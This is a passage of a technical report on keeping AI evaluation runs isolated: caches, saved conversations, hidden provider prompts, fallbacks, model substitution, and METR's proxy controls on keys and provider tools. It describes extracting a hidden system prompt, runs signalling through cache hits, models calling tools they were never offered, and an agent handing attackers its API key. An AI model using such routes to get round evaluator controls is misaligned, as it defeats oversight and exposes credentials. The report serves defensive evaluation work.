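The OpenAI result is the weakest, since Fahey's general rule required hits in more than half of the requests. But the prompts were random, so even a few hits are hard to explain without sharing. The sharing disappeared when users gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials, which is good evidence that OpenRouter's pooled credentials caused it.

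Fahey's tests also show why an evaluator should use the provider's count of cached tokens, rather than response times, to detect cache hits. When Fahey called Groq directly from a single account, cache hits were slower on average than misses, although Groq's counts confirmed that the cache was working. Fahey's warning that an attacker could reconstruct other users' prompts goes further than the evidence. Fahey credits Gu and colleagues with showing that this is feasible, but their paper reports that it is not.

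Fahey points out that any proxy with shared credentials could have the same effect, including one an organisation builds itself. For prompt caching, this is a small concern if everyone behind the proxy is allowed to see the same material. It matters more if one team is testing an unreleased model or using questions that other teams should not see.

### Saved conversations and responses

Some APIs save conversations so that the caller does not have to resend the full history with each request. The caller includes the saved conversation's ID, and the provider supplies the earlier text. OpenAI's API places the conversation's saved items before the new input and, once the response is complete, adds the new input and output to the conversation.

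Saved conversation text can change an answer completely, because the model receives it as part of its prompt. An evaluator might send only one sentence and the conversation's ID, and the model would also receive an entire earlier attempt at the task. If two runs use the same conversation, each can add material that the other will receive later.

A request can instead continue from one earlier response. OpenAI lets a caller prepare this starting point without generating any output, so a log that contains only the model's answers would omit that step. OpenAI's *Input Items* describes a call that lists the saved inputs for a given response ID, optionally with search results and image addresses. An evaluator can use this call to see what the model received, but another caller with access to the same store may be able to see it too.

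How long a provider keeps saved exchanges depends on its storage terms, including any zero-data-retention agreement, and on whether the caller deletes them, so evaluators can't assume they will be gone by the next run.

#### METR's rule for a shared store

METR's proxy can send requests to models on Amazon Bedrock. It signs them all with its own Amazon credentials, so Bedrock treats all the people and runs behind the proxy as one customer with one store of saved responses. If the proxy passed on every request unchanged, a run that had the ID of another run's response might be able to continue from it, since the shared credentials would give Bedrock no grounds to reject the request.

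METR blocks this in two ways. The proxy turns off storage for every request to Bedrock's version of the Responses API, which keeps new exchanges out of the shared store. It also rejects any request that refers to an earlier response or a saved conversation. This still matters with storage off, because material could have reached the store another way.

The proxy also refuses background requests, in which the caller receives an ID immediately and collects the answer later, because the provider has to store the answer in the meantime. METR's rule causes little inconvenience for most evaluations, since a harness can send the full history with each request. Doing so also gives the evaluator a record of everything the model received from earlier turns.

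### Uploaded files and code containers

An uploaded file can stay with the provider after a run, and later requests can refer to it by its ID. If the provider lets a later request reopen a code container, programs, notes and results from one run may still be there when the next one starts.

Files or software left in a container by an earlier run can change a model's answer. A model that finds a working solution there has a much easier task than one that starts with an empty directory. Leftover software can also help, because the second run doesn't have to spend time building it. The provider's access rules and expiry times determine who can reach this material and for how long, so creating a new container for each run is safer than relying on an old one to expire.

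Evaluators can also avoid stored files by putting the files' contents directly in the request. Operators can set METR's proxy to reject file IDs and web addresses in requests but still accept images and files sent in full. This setting is off by default and applies only to runs that use restricted credentials at METR's strict isolation level.

The harness can also link runs by reusing uploaded files. Inspect reuses a file already uploaded to Google if a later request contains the same bytes. UK AISI reports that, until October 2026, Inspect could send the file with the earlier upload's format label, for example if two tasks used the same bytes under different labels. It now reuses an upload only when both the label and the account match. An evaluator who sees a model misread a file should therefore check what the provider received before attributing the error to the model.

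### Saved web pages and search results

Stored copies of web pages, such as those in OpenAI's cached mode and Amazon's own index, can change an answer just as live pages can. These copies may come from an index that serves many customers. If so, using a separate account for each run does not isolate what the runs can find.

Stored pages usually link runs by giving them a common source. If the index holds a walkthrough of a test, every run with access to search may find it. The search tool may also keep returning leaked answers for a while after a website removes them, because the index has its own copy. But if the provider refreshes the index between two runs, the same query can return different pages, and a change in the score may have little to do with the model.

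A run cannot normally pass its private work to another run through a search index. It would first have to publish the work somewhere the index covers, or send it to a service that publishes it there.

### An example with two runs on one account

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same puzzle at 10:00 and again at 10:20, from the same account. The instructions, tool descriptions and puzzle total 6,000 tokens. In the first run, the model finds the solution, a 12-character code, and saves it in a file in the provider's container. The second run is supposed to start with nothing saved from the first.

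| What remains from the first run | How the second run could use it | Could it reveal the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value states for the prompt | By sending a prompt with the same beginning | No, it only makes the start faster and cheaper |
| A saved response or conversation | By including its ID in a request | Yes, the provider adds the earlier text to the prompt |
| The file or the container | By including its ID in a request | Yes, if the model opens the file |
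| A stored copy of a web page | By searching for it or loading it | Only if the page contains the code |

The prompt cache may hold states for the whole first run, including the part where the model wrote the code. But the second request contains only the 6,000 opening tokens, so it can't reuse the states from the model's own work. With Anthropic's default lifetime, the cache would have expired by 10:20 unless another request had kept it active, and the second run would lose its faster start too.

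A model that could write its own requests might try to use the cache to check a guess, but it would already need the right code and all the text before it in the first run. Two cooperating runs could in principle signal to each other through cache hits and misses, although neither Gu and colleagues nor Fahey tested this.

The practical danger is that a request in one run will include an ID from another. If the harness writes every request, a programming mistake could cause this, for example by creating one conversation for the whole test instead of one per attempt. If a coding agent writes the requests, it may be able to supply an ID itself. An evaluator can rule out much of this by checking that the first request of each run contains no reference to a saved response, conversation, file or container.

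### The evaluator's own output cache

Evaluation software may also save the model's answers on the evaluator's machines. When a request repeats an earlier one, the software reuses the saved answer instead of contacting the provider. This saves money when an evaluator restarts a failed test or changes the scoring, but it causes trouble when a test deliberately repeats a request to get new answers.

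Models often give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run each task several times. If the cache identifies a request only by its contents, the first run calls the model and later runs return copies of its answer. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each task. If all 1,000 attempts are independent, the standard error of the score is about 1.6 percentage points. If 900 of them are copies, the standard error is 5 points, but a calculation that assumes independence will still give 1.6.

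Copies also distort a test of whether a model can succeed at least once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. One attempt and nine copies of it give only a 10% chance, so the evaluator would seriously underestimate what the model could do with repeated tries.

Longer tasks can have the same problem. The first request is the same in every attempt, so the cache returns the same first tool call. If the sandbox then returns the same output, the second request is also the same, and the attempts stay identical until something in a request differs, such as a timestamp. The attempts may then look different in the log even though they share most of their decisions.

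An evaluator can prevent this by including the attempt number in the cache key or by turning the cache off for repeated trials. The expiry time also needs checking. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed an error in Inspect that gave some caches a one-week lifetime when the evaluator had set them never to expire. A test resumed after that week could have combined saved answers with new ones. Inspect now also logs the provider's response IDs, so evaluators can check that ten separate calls to the model produced ten different IDs, as they should.

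## Undocumented behaviour and uncertainty about which model answered

Between a request and its answer, a provider can add instructions, block the request, pass it to another model, or replace the model's reasoning with a summary. Ten different response IDs therefore show that the provider answered ten times, but not that the same model answered each time or that it received only what the evaluator sent. Providers document some of these interventions, and users have discovered others from odd answers. The rest are only suspected or possible.

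| What the provider can do | Case | Evidence | Does the response reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add instructions | A hidden prompt with the date in GPT-5's API, 2025 | Users observed it | No |
| Block a request | Safety classifiers on Claude models, 2026 | Anthropic documents it | Yes, usually with a reason |
| Pass a request to a fallback model | Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model, 2026 | Anthropic documents it | Yes in the API, if the harness keeps the right fields |
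| Weaken the answer | Claude Fable 5's first safeguard for AI development, June 2026 | Anthropic documented it, then withdrew it | No |
| Serve a new version under an old name | Two retired DeepSeek names, 2026 | Inspect's release notes record it | Not if the log keeps only the requested name |
| Lower the numerical precision | An OpenAI embedding model, 2024 | Researchers suspected it | No |
| Return a summary of the reasoning | Depends on the account and the request | METR documents it | Not reliably |
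| Apply experimental features | Two versions of Anthropic's fallback feature, 2026 | Anthropic documents it | Only in part |

### Instructions added by the provider

API callers can send a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and getting the right answer, although the request did not contain the date. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so the caller's system prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

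Another user got GPT-5 to reproduce what seems to be the hidden text, which included a default level of verbosity. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* posted a similar text for GPT-5.2, with the verbosity set to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. A model has no clock, so the date is good evidence of a hidden prompt. The exact wording is less certain because models can garble or invent a prompt when asked to repeat it, but both extracts describe the same unusual verbosity setting.

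A hidden date can contradict a task set on a fictional date, and it changes the prompt daily. The verbosity setting could lower a score if graders reward detail. According to the GPT-5.2 extract, the model should defer to the developer's length requirements, so an evaluator can probably avoid this by stating how long answers should be.

OpenAI seems to have acknowledged an earlier case in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread about an older model. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the company had added text to improve answers about recent events. They described such additions as rare and regretted that OpenAI had not documented this one.

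### Safety classifiers and fallback models

Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier declines a request to a recent Claude model, the API returns a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually names a category, such as cyber harm, biological harm or help with developing competing AI models. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

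In the plain API, the refusal is final unless the caller has set up a fallback. The caller can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one for each category. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where the output switches from one model to another. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, not an overloaded server.

If a classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the final answer is the work of two models. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. An evaluator who changes only the streaming setting may therefore get an answer written by one model instead of two.

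Anthropic also remembers the switch for about an hour. Later requests in the same conversation go directly to the fallback model, and since no model has declined them, their responses have no marker. The harness has to check the response's model name and its list of attempts instead. Anthropic identifies the conversation by a hash of its opening text and keeps the record for the whole organisation. A second run with the same opening could therefore, in principle, go directly to the fallback model because the first run switched to it.

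Finished products behave differently from the plain API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps switched models automatically at the launch of Claude Fable 5 and notified the user. In some other interfaces, switching was automatic and customers could not configure it. Anthropic lists Claude Code among the products that switch automatically, so this also concerns evaluators who test a coding agent as customers use it.

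*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response, so a harness that saved only responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Among other testers, Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one score with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Readers comparing Fable 5's published scores need to know which method each tester used.

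Anthropic says the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the model opens halfway through a harmless task can trigger a switch even if the evaluator's question would not. Anthropic also mentions account trust signals as part of its work to reduce false alarms. If it uses them, an evaluator's account could get more or fewer refusals than an ordinary customer's, but Anthropic has not reported such a difference.

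The fallback model can change too. Opus 4.8 was the fallback when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, but in August Anthropic described sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Two tests of "Fable 5 with fallback" may therefore involve different pairs of models.

### A safeguard that users could not see

In June 2026, Anthropic also released Fable 5 with a safeguard that left no sign in the response. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of the system card. For requests about developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 would not refuse or fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective, using methods such as:

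- changing the prompt
- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds or adjusts a small set of weights

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But an evaluator testing whether a model can do AI research would be much more likely than a typical user to send the affected requests.

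Researchers objected, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days. It apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. Flagged requests in the apps now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

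The safeguard became known because Anthropic disclosed it. A single response would have correctly named Fable 5 as the model, and an evaluator would have had little reason to suspect that a poor answer was deliberate. The episode shows that one provider briefly used a hidden safeguard, but it is not evidence that other providers do the same.

### New versions under old names

Providers sometimes keep an old model name working after they retire the model. UK AISI noted in September 2026 that two retired names for DeepSeek's V4 Flash models now lead to the newer V4.1 Flash. An evaluator who repeats an old test under the old name will get a different model, and a log that records only the requested name will not show the change.

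The software around a model can also change. Fortune reports that Anthropic faced complaints earlier in 2026 after quietly changing Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. For an evaluator who tests the model and the software together, such a change has much the same effect as a new model version.

A change in numerical precision would be harder to notice. Providers can save memory by storing a model's weights or intermediate values with fewer digits, which slightly changes the model's output. Gu and colleagues suspected something similar in an OpenAI embedding model. A model's name does not show what precision the provider uses.

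The evaluator's own harness can substitute a model as well. Since October 2026, Inspect has used the model under test and logged a warning whenever a coding agent in an Inspect sandbox requests a model name that Inspect does not recognise. If an agent normally gives small jobs to a cheaper model, the model under test may do those jobs too.

### Raw and summarised reasoning

A provider may return all of a model's reasoning, a summary of it, or none of it. An evaluator looking for signs of deception or awareness of the test needs to know which, because a summary may omit those signs.

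METR records separately for each route to a model whether it returns raw reasoning, since the route often determines this. Some providers return raw reasoning only to a particular account or organisation, or only when the request includes a certain option. METR usually gives each route its own model name, for example one ending in "with-cot" and one in "no-cot", so the evaluation log shows which route produced a transcript. If a route's behaviour changes, METR recommends creating a new name instead of changing the label on the old one.

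The label can also be "unknown", and METR warns against treating that as "no". An evaluator who wrongly assumes a transcript contains no raw reasoning may share it too freely. The opposite mistake may lead them to treat a summary as the model's full reasoning. An administrator sets the label by hand, so its accuracy depends on what the administrator knows about the route. The label does not change what METR's proxy requests.

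Software between the harness and the provider can add to the uncertainty. According to UK AISI, older versions of the gateway LiteLLM returned no reasoning from recent Claude models even when the evaluator had set a reasoning effort. Inspect now requests reasoning summaries by default when an evaluator sets a reasoning effort for these models through LiteLLM.

Evaluators cannot always solve this by asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic has a refusal category for requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning. Common triggers include a "scratchpad" section in the prompt and a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. Many older harnesses use such prompts, so a test that worked on earlier models may produce refusals on newer ones. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category and advises callers to change the prompt.

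### Experimental features

Providers often release experimental features to selected accounts, or to callers who add a special header to their requests. With the July 2026 version of the header for Anthropic's fallback feature, for example, a request that uses a particular thinking mode of Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5, which answers with thinking turned off. With the June version, the API rejects the same request in advance unless the caller has chosen a thinking setting for the fallback. The response names Sonnet 5 as the model that answered, but callers cannot tell from the name that thinking was off.

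Until October 2026, when Inspect sent requests to a provider as a batch, one request's headers could apply to others in the batch. Inspect now puts requests with different headers in separate batches. Account settings are harder to trace because they do not appear in the request. METR describes cases in which two accounts reach the same Anthropic model but only one has a certain feature. METR's proxy can require or forbid particular headers for each route.

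### Calls to tools that the request never offered

Some APIs do not prevent a model from calling tools that are missing from the request's tool list. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, published by the company Answer.AI, Czapla (2026) describes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 called a function it had not been given. The API passed the call on, and Czapla's software ran it.

To reproduce this, Czapla offered Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool for reading web pages, told it that it could also use a function called "read_secret", and asked it to run that function. The model produced the call, and Anthropic's API returned it as an ordinary tool call. In another demonstration, Czapla gave Claude Sonnet permission only to list issues on GitHub, but the model called a different function, which returned Czapla's email address.

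Czapla reports similar behaviour from Google's and xAI's models, though with more artificial prompts. OpenAI's API usually restricts the model's output to the format of the listed tools, which tends to turn an attempt to call an unlisted tool into a call to a listed one. Czapla tried Anthropic's version of this restriction and found that it accepted at most 20 tools and took about a minute to prepare when given 15.

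These demonstrations do not measure how often the behaviour occurs. Adding an exclamation mark to one prompt made Opus 4.6 decline, and Czapla notes that models refuse almost every time. Czapla also had to switch off a software check that normally blocks the call. The tests date from February 2026, and providers may have changed their APIs since.

For evaluators, the risk is that the harness will run a function it did not offer the model. The harness should check every call against the list of functions offered in that request and reject any that are not on it. This matters most when the harness can reach more functions than it offers the model, for example through an MCP server. Czapla's examples all involve functions that the caller's software ran, so they are not evidence that a provider would run its own web search when the caller had not enabled it.

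### Recording which model served a request

A harness can save the information Anthropic returns about Claude fallbacks. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect logs both the requested model and the one that answered, and counts the fallbacks in each attempt at a task. Inspect supports fallbacks only on Anthropic's API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, it gives a warning and ignores the setting, so the same task may end in a refusal there and in an Opus answer on Anthropic's API. By default, a refusal usually scores zero, like a wrong answer. An evaluator can tell the two apart by setting Inspect to treat refusals as errors.

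Since October 2026, Inspect has also priced each request at the rates of the model that served it. Pricing a cheaper model's answers at the requested model's rates could end a test with a spending limit too early. The correction also covers Azure deployments and services such as OpenRouter that choose between models.

Inspect's estimate can still be too low. Anthropic charges for some categories of refusal even if the model has produced no output. UK AISI states that a fallback response does not include the category, so Inspect leaves those charges out. But Anthropic's current documentation shows a category in the marker between the two models' output, so a later version of Inspect may be able to count those charges.

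### Statistical tests of model identity

All these records depend on the provider reporting the model correctly. A statistical test uses the model's answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a two-sample problem. The evaluator collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, using the same prompts and settings, and tests the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same probability distribution.

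Their test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and k measures the similarity of two answers, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for an average. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by comparing two answers position by position and counting the matches. If both sources have the same distribution, the three terms cancel out. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the result is larger than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77%, meaning that it typically detected an altered model in about three-quarters of trials.

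Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, while a substitute gives each answer half the time. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. If the provider sends only a quarter of requests to the substitute, "yes" makes up 65% of the answers and MMD² falls to 0.005, a sixteenth of the earlier value. The evaluator then needs roughly sixteen times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well.

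*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how API providers could serve something other than the open-weight model they advertise. A provider might run the model at lower precision, substitute another model on only some requests, or recognise a benchmark and use the right model for it. Tests that relied only on output text were weak at detecting subtle or adaptive changes. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, allow a stronger test, but many APIs do not return them.

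Evaluators can run their own trusted copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they usually have only the developer's own API. They can compare a reseller's answers with that API's, or this month's answers with last month's, but neither comparison can show that the developer was serving the model it named.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied such tests to unofficial services they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer it, without documenting where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. They then tested three of the services in depth, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, for a total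 of 24 endpoints.

LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, identifies the model behind an endpoint by sending a fixed set of questions, turning the answers into a list of numbers, and finding the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints tested matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their distance from its fingerprint was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

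In some cases the likely substitute was much cheaper. Two services sold GPT-5 but gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues call a match evidence of substitution, not proof.

They also checked their methods on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute.

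| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap fingerprints | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should fail by chance, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures. The equality test rejected the null hypothesis in 40 of 66 comparisons between a reseller and the official API. At the researchers' 5% threshold, chance would account for about three rejections.

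Services that appeared to run the right model sometimes scored far below the official version. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were identified as that model, yet their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. On a mathematics test, one service's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official version. Its fingerprint matched, and the equality test found a significant difference in its answers on GPQA but not on the mathematics test. The cause of the lower scores is unknown. A reseller might, for example, use the right model with different settings or cut its answers short.

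Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal a substitution. One service appears to have substituted Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o mini. On the science questions in GPQA, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%, so an evaluator who checked a reseller with GPQA alone could easily have accepted the wrong model. The gap was much wider on the mathematics test, where GPT-4o mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3%.

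Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers and excluded documented channels such as Azure and OpenRouter. They used the developers' own APIs as the baseline, so their results are not evidence that developers substitute models. They also do not extend their findings on model identity to the other 14 resellers.

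## How a model proxy can restrict what the provider does

Although evaluators cannot control what happens on a provider's servers, they can use a model proxy to limit which requests get there. The proxy is well placed to do this because it receives every request in readable form before the provider acts on it. It can refuse, for example, a request that declares web search or tells the provider to load a file. The proxy has to check each request before forwarding it, because a provider-run tool has usually finished running by the time the answer comes back.

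### The checks, in order

The proxy needs a policy for each run, made up of four allowlists: models (M), provider-run tools (T), types of content (C) and optional headers (H). If M(r), T(r), C(r) and H(r) are the corresponding items in a request r, the proxy forwards r unchanged only if

M(r) ⊆ M, T(r) ⊆ T, C(r) ⊆ C and H(r) ⊆ H

In other words, every item in the request has to be on the matching list. The full procedure has eight steps:

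1. Authenticate the run. The request arrives with a token, which tells the proxy which run sent it.
2. Look up the run's policy. This has to come from the signed token or the proxy's own records, because a model that writes its own requests can put anything in the body.
3. Parse the request. If the proxy does not recognise the API format or cannot read the body, it refuses the request.
4. Check each tool, content part, header and named model against the allowlists.
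5. If an item is not on its list, refuse the request or rewrite it so that it complies.
6. Add the provider's API key and forward the request.
7. Inspect the answer for anything the policy does not permit, such as search results or an unexpected model name.
8. Log the request, the decision and the answer.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. A request may list fallback models as well as the main one. The proxy has to distinguish tools the provider runs from tools the harness runs, and a tool's name is not enough, since a harness may name its own function "web_search". Content parts can be nested, such as an image inside the result of an earlier tool call, so the proxy has to search the whole request. It also has to check the IDs of files, saved responses and saved conversations.

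An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because providers keep adding features. If a provider releases a new search tool, a proxy with a blocklist will forward requests for it until someone adds the tool to the list, while a proxy with an allowlist will refuse them until someone reviews and approves the tool.

The proxy and the provider must also interpret a request in the same way. Otherwise, if a field is repeated, the proxy may approve one instruction while the provider follows another. Middleman, the proxy in METR's evaluation platform Hawk, guards against this in the header that switches on Anthropic's experimental features. According to METR, Middleman combines repeated copies of the header into one list, as Anthropic does. If a model has forbidden features, Middleman ignores capitalisation when checking for them and refuses entries with unusual characters, because METR does not know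 whether Anthropic would accept such variants.

If the proxy adds the API key only after its checks, a refused request never carries the key. NVIDIA's *supervisor middleware* describes the same order for agent sandboxes: check the network policy, check the request, then allow, deny or change it, and add the provider's credentials last.

Inspecting the answer is a weaker control than checking the request, because by the time the proxy finds an unauthorised search, the query has already left the provider. The proxy can still withhold the results from the model's next step or end the run. If the answer is streamed, the proxy must also check each piece before passing it on.

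### Five sample requests

Suppose a policy lets a run send text and inline images (included as data within the request) to one model, but doesn't permit provider-run tools. The table compares a proxy that refuses anything outside this policy with one that lets the provider reach a list of approved domains.

| Request | What the proxy finds | Proxy that refuses | Proxy that filters by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
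| A question in plain text | A permitted model and text only | Forwards it | Forwards it |
| A question with an inline image | Image data inside the request | Forwards it | Forwards it |
| A question with an image given by its web address | A content reference | Refuses it | Checks the address against the list and removes it if the domain is not approved |
| A question that declares web search | A provider-run tool | Refuses it | Adds the approved domains to the tool's settings and forwards it |
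| A question with a content part of an unknown type | A type that is not on the list | Refuses it | Should refuse it, because it cannot tell whether the part contains an address |

A plain-text request is safe only if the proxy also checks the requested model. For example, OpenAI's search model in the Chat Completions API searches before every answer, even if the request declares no tools. Whoever approves a model for offline tests therefore has to know whether it searches by default.

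An inline image needs no outside connection because the provider already has the data. Even if the image shows a web address, the model cannot open it without a tool. An image given by its address makes the provider contact another server. The image it fetches may contain the answer to the test, and the address can carry private text to the site's owner.

The model may never use web search, even when a request declares it. The proxy still has to decide whether to allow the tool before forwarding the request, because the model makes its choice later, on the provider's servers.

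### Keeping provider keys away from the model

Filtering works only if requests have to pass through the proxy. Anyone who has the provider's API key and can connect to the provider directly can bypass the proxy and use every feature the account allows.

METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes Hawk as a platform for running Inspect evaluations on Amazon's cloud. Hawk doesn't give the provider's key to the runner or the sandbox. The runner calls Middleman with a short-lived login token, as METR explains, and the sandbox has no model credentials. Hawk rejects evaluation configurations that set an API key directly.

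Middleman then uses its own credentials to call the provider. An administrator can edit the address to which Middleman sends a model's requests, and could in principle collect a key by entering the address of their own server. To prevent this, Middleman has a separate list of the hosts that may receive each key, and requests to any other host fail. METR recommends reviewing changes to this list as carefully as decisions to make someone an administrator.

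Hawk protects some other passwords and access tokens in a similar way. If a sandbox needs to download files from a private account, a separate proxy for the sandbox's web traffic can add the access token to requests that match a rule. The agent can then use the token without seeing it. If the website repeats the request's headers in its reply, however, the agent could see the token, so METR tells evaluators to limit the rule to specific pages.

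The token that a run uses also needs limits, because task code runs in the runner's process, outside the sandbox. A Hawk run uses either "user credentials" or "restricted credentials", by default or by choice depending on the installation. With user credentials, the runner holds the access token of the person who launched the run. METR's *Security* warns that code in the evaluation can then read that person's whole history of model requests and, if the person is an administrator, stop other people's runs or edit their results. With restricted credentials, the run has its own token and, according to METR's *running evaluations*, can call only the models that the run declares.

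### The theft of a METR API key

An incident at METR shows the risk of letting an agent hold a provider key. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that attackers had stolen an API key in March and used it for three weeks. The credits they used would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given them to METR for free.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held the key. The researcher had put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a fault in its AI-written app silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. METR suspects that the attackers were searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents. After finding the server, they asked an agent for its API key. They also gave themselves lasting access to the server.

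METR took weeks to notice because its evaluations normally use many tokens, and tests of unreleased models often produce spurious errors about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill drew attention to the problem, and METR could not set a spending limit on that key.

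The key gave access only to public models. METR treats keys as more sensitive if they give access to unreleased models, models without production safeguards or hidden chains of thought, and the researcher had no access to such keys. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The damage could have been much worse with a more sensitive key, which is a good reason not to use one key for everything.

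The incident shows that instructions to an agent are poor protection for a key the agent can read. It isn't evidence that Hawk's separation of credentials failed, because it happened outside Hawk's sandboxes and the attackers were human. Short-lived tokens would have helped only in part, because attackers with continuing access to the server could have copied each new token after the old one expired.

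METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, added spending alerts where it can, and set up monitoring for unusual use of keys. A proxy can help with that monitoring because it can attribute requests to individual users and runs. It cannot record requests made with a stolen provider key, because they go directly to the provider, so the evaluator has to get that information from the provider's usage records.

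### What Middleman refuses

When its restriction on provider-run tools is active, Middleman refuses four classes of request, which METR lists as follows:

- a request for the provider's web search or page retrieval (a tool that Google calls "URL context")
- a request to connect a code-execution container at the provider to the network
- a request in which an image or file appears only as a web address or an ID
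- a request containing any kind of content that Middleman does not recognise

Middleman still forwards inline images and files. The second class covers only containers with network access, so a model may still be able to run code in an offline container on the provider's servers. Such a container keeps the test offline but gives the model computing resources outside the evaluator's sandbox.

METR also counts remote connectors as provider-run tools, but the four classes do not mention them. Middleman applies other rules to every run with restricted credentials, and those rules may cover connectors. An evaluator should check METR's list of rejected fields for Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini, or send a harmless test request, before relying on the restriction to block connectors.

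Refusing unknown types protects against content types that a provider adds after METR wrote its rules. It will sometimes block a harmless request, but the evaluator finds out immediately because the task fails with an error. If Middleman forwarded unknown types, a new kind of file reference could let in outside material without anyone noticing.

#### Error messages that leave out the setting

When the proxy refuses a request, it returns an error such as "content referenced by URL or file ID is not supported". The message identifies the rejected item but leaves out the setting that would allow it, in case the model under evaluation sent the request.

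The benefit is probably modest, because a model in the sandbox should not be able to change the setting and still learns which feature is unavailable. But the message resembles an ordinary API limitation, so it gives the model less information about the evaluator's controls. To avoid confusing the evaluator, Hawk prints a warning that names the setting when someone launches an affected run. If a request fails later, the error appears in the evaluation log.

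Middleman gives the same response for a model that does not exist and for one that the caller may not use, so nobody can discover unreleased models by guessing names. METR says Middleman also checks models named as fallbacks, in advisor tools, and in the routing options of OpenRouter and Gemini. Without these checks, a run could name a permitted model as its main choice and reach a forbidden one through another field.

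When a request breaks its rules, Middleman usually refuses it instead of rewriting it. For example, it never adds or removes features in Anthropic's header for experimental features. If a required feature is missing or a forbidden one is present, the request fails, and the caller has to correct it. Middleman does rewrite requests to Amazon Bedrock, turning off storage and removing an automatic caching instruction that Bedrock does not accept.

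### When the restriction applies

By default, Hawk does not refuse the four classes of request. The installation's operator has to enable the restriction, which then covers only evaluation sets (groups of tasks that Hawk launches together) that run at the strict isolation level with restricted credentials.

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The operator has enabled the restriction, which is off by default | Middleman applies only its usual rules for restricted runs |
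| The evaluation set as a whole runs at the strict level | Provider-run tools stay available, even to individual tasks marked strict |
| The run uses restricted credentials | The restriction does not apply at any isolation level |
| The evaluation set has not opted out | All its tasks may use provider-run tools |
| The run started or resumed after the operator enabled the restriction | It keeps its earlier permissions |
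| Middleman's version supports the restriction | It accepts the run's token and refuses nothing more |

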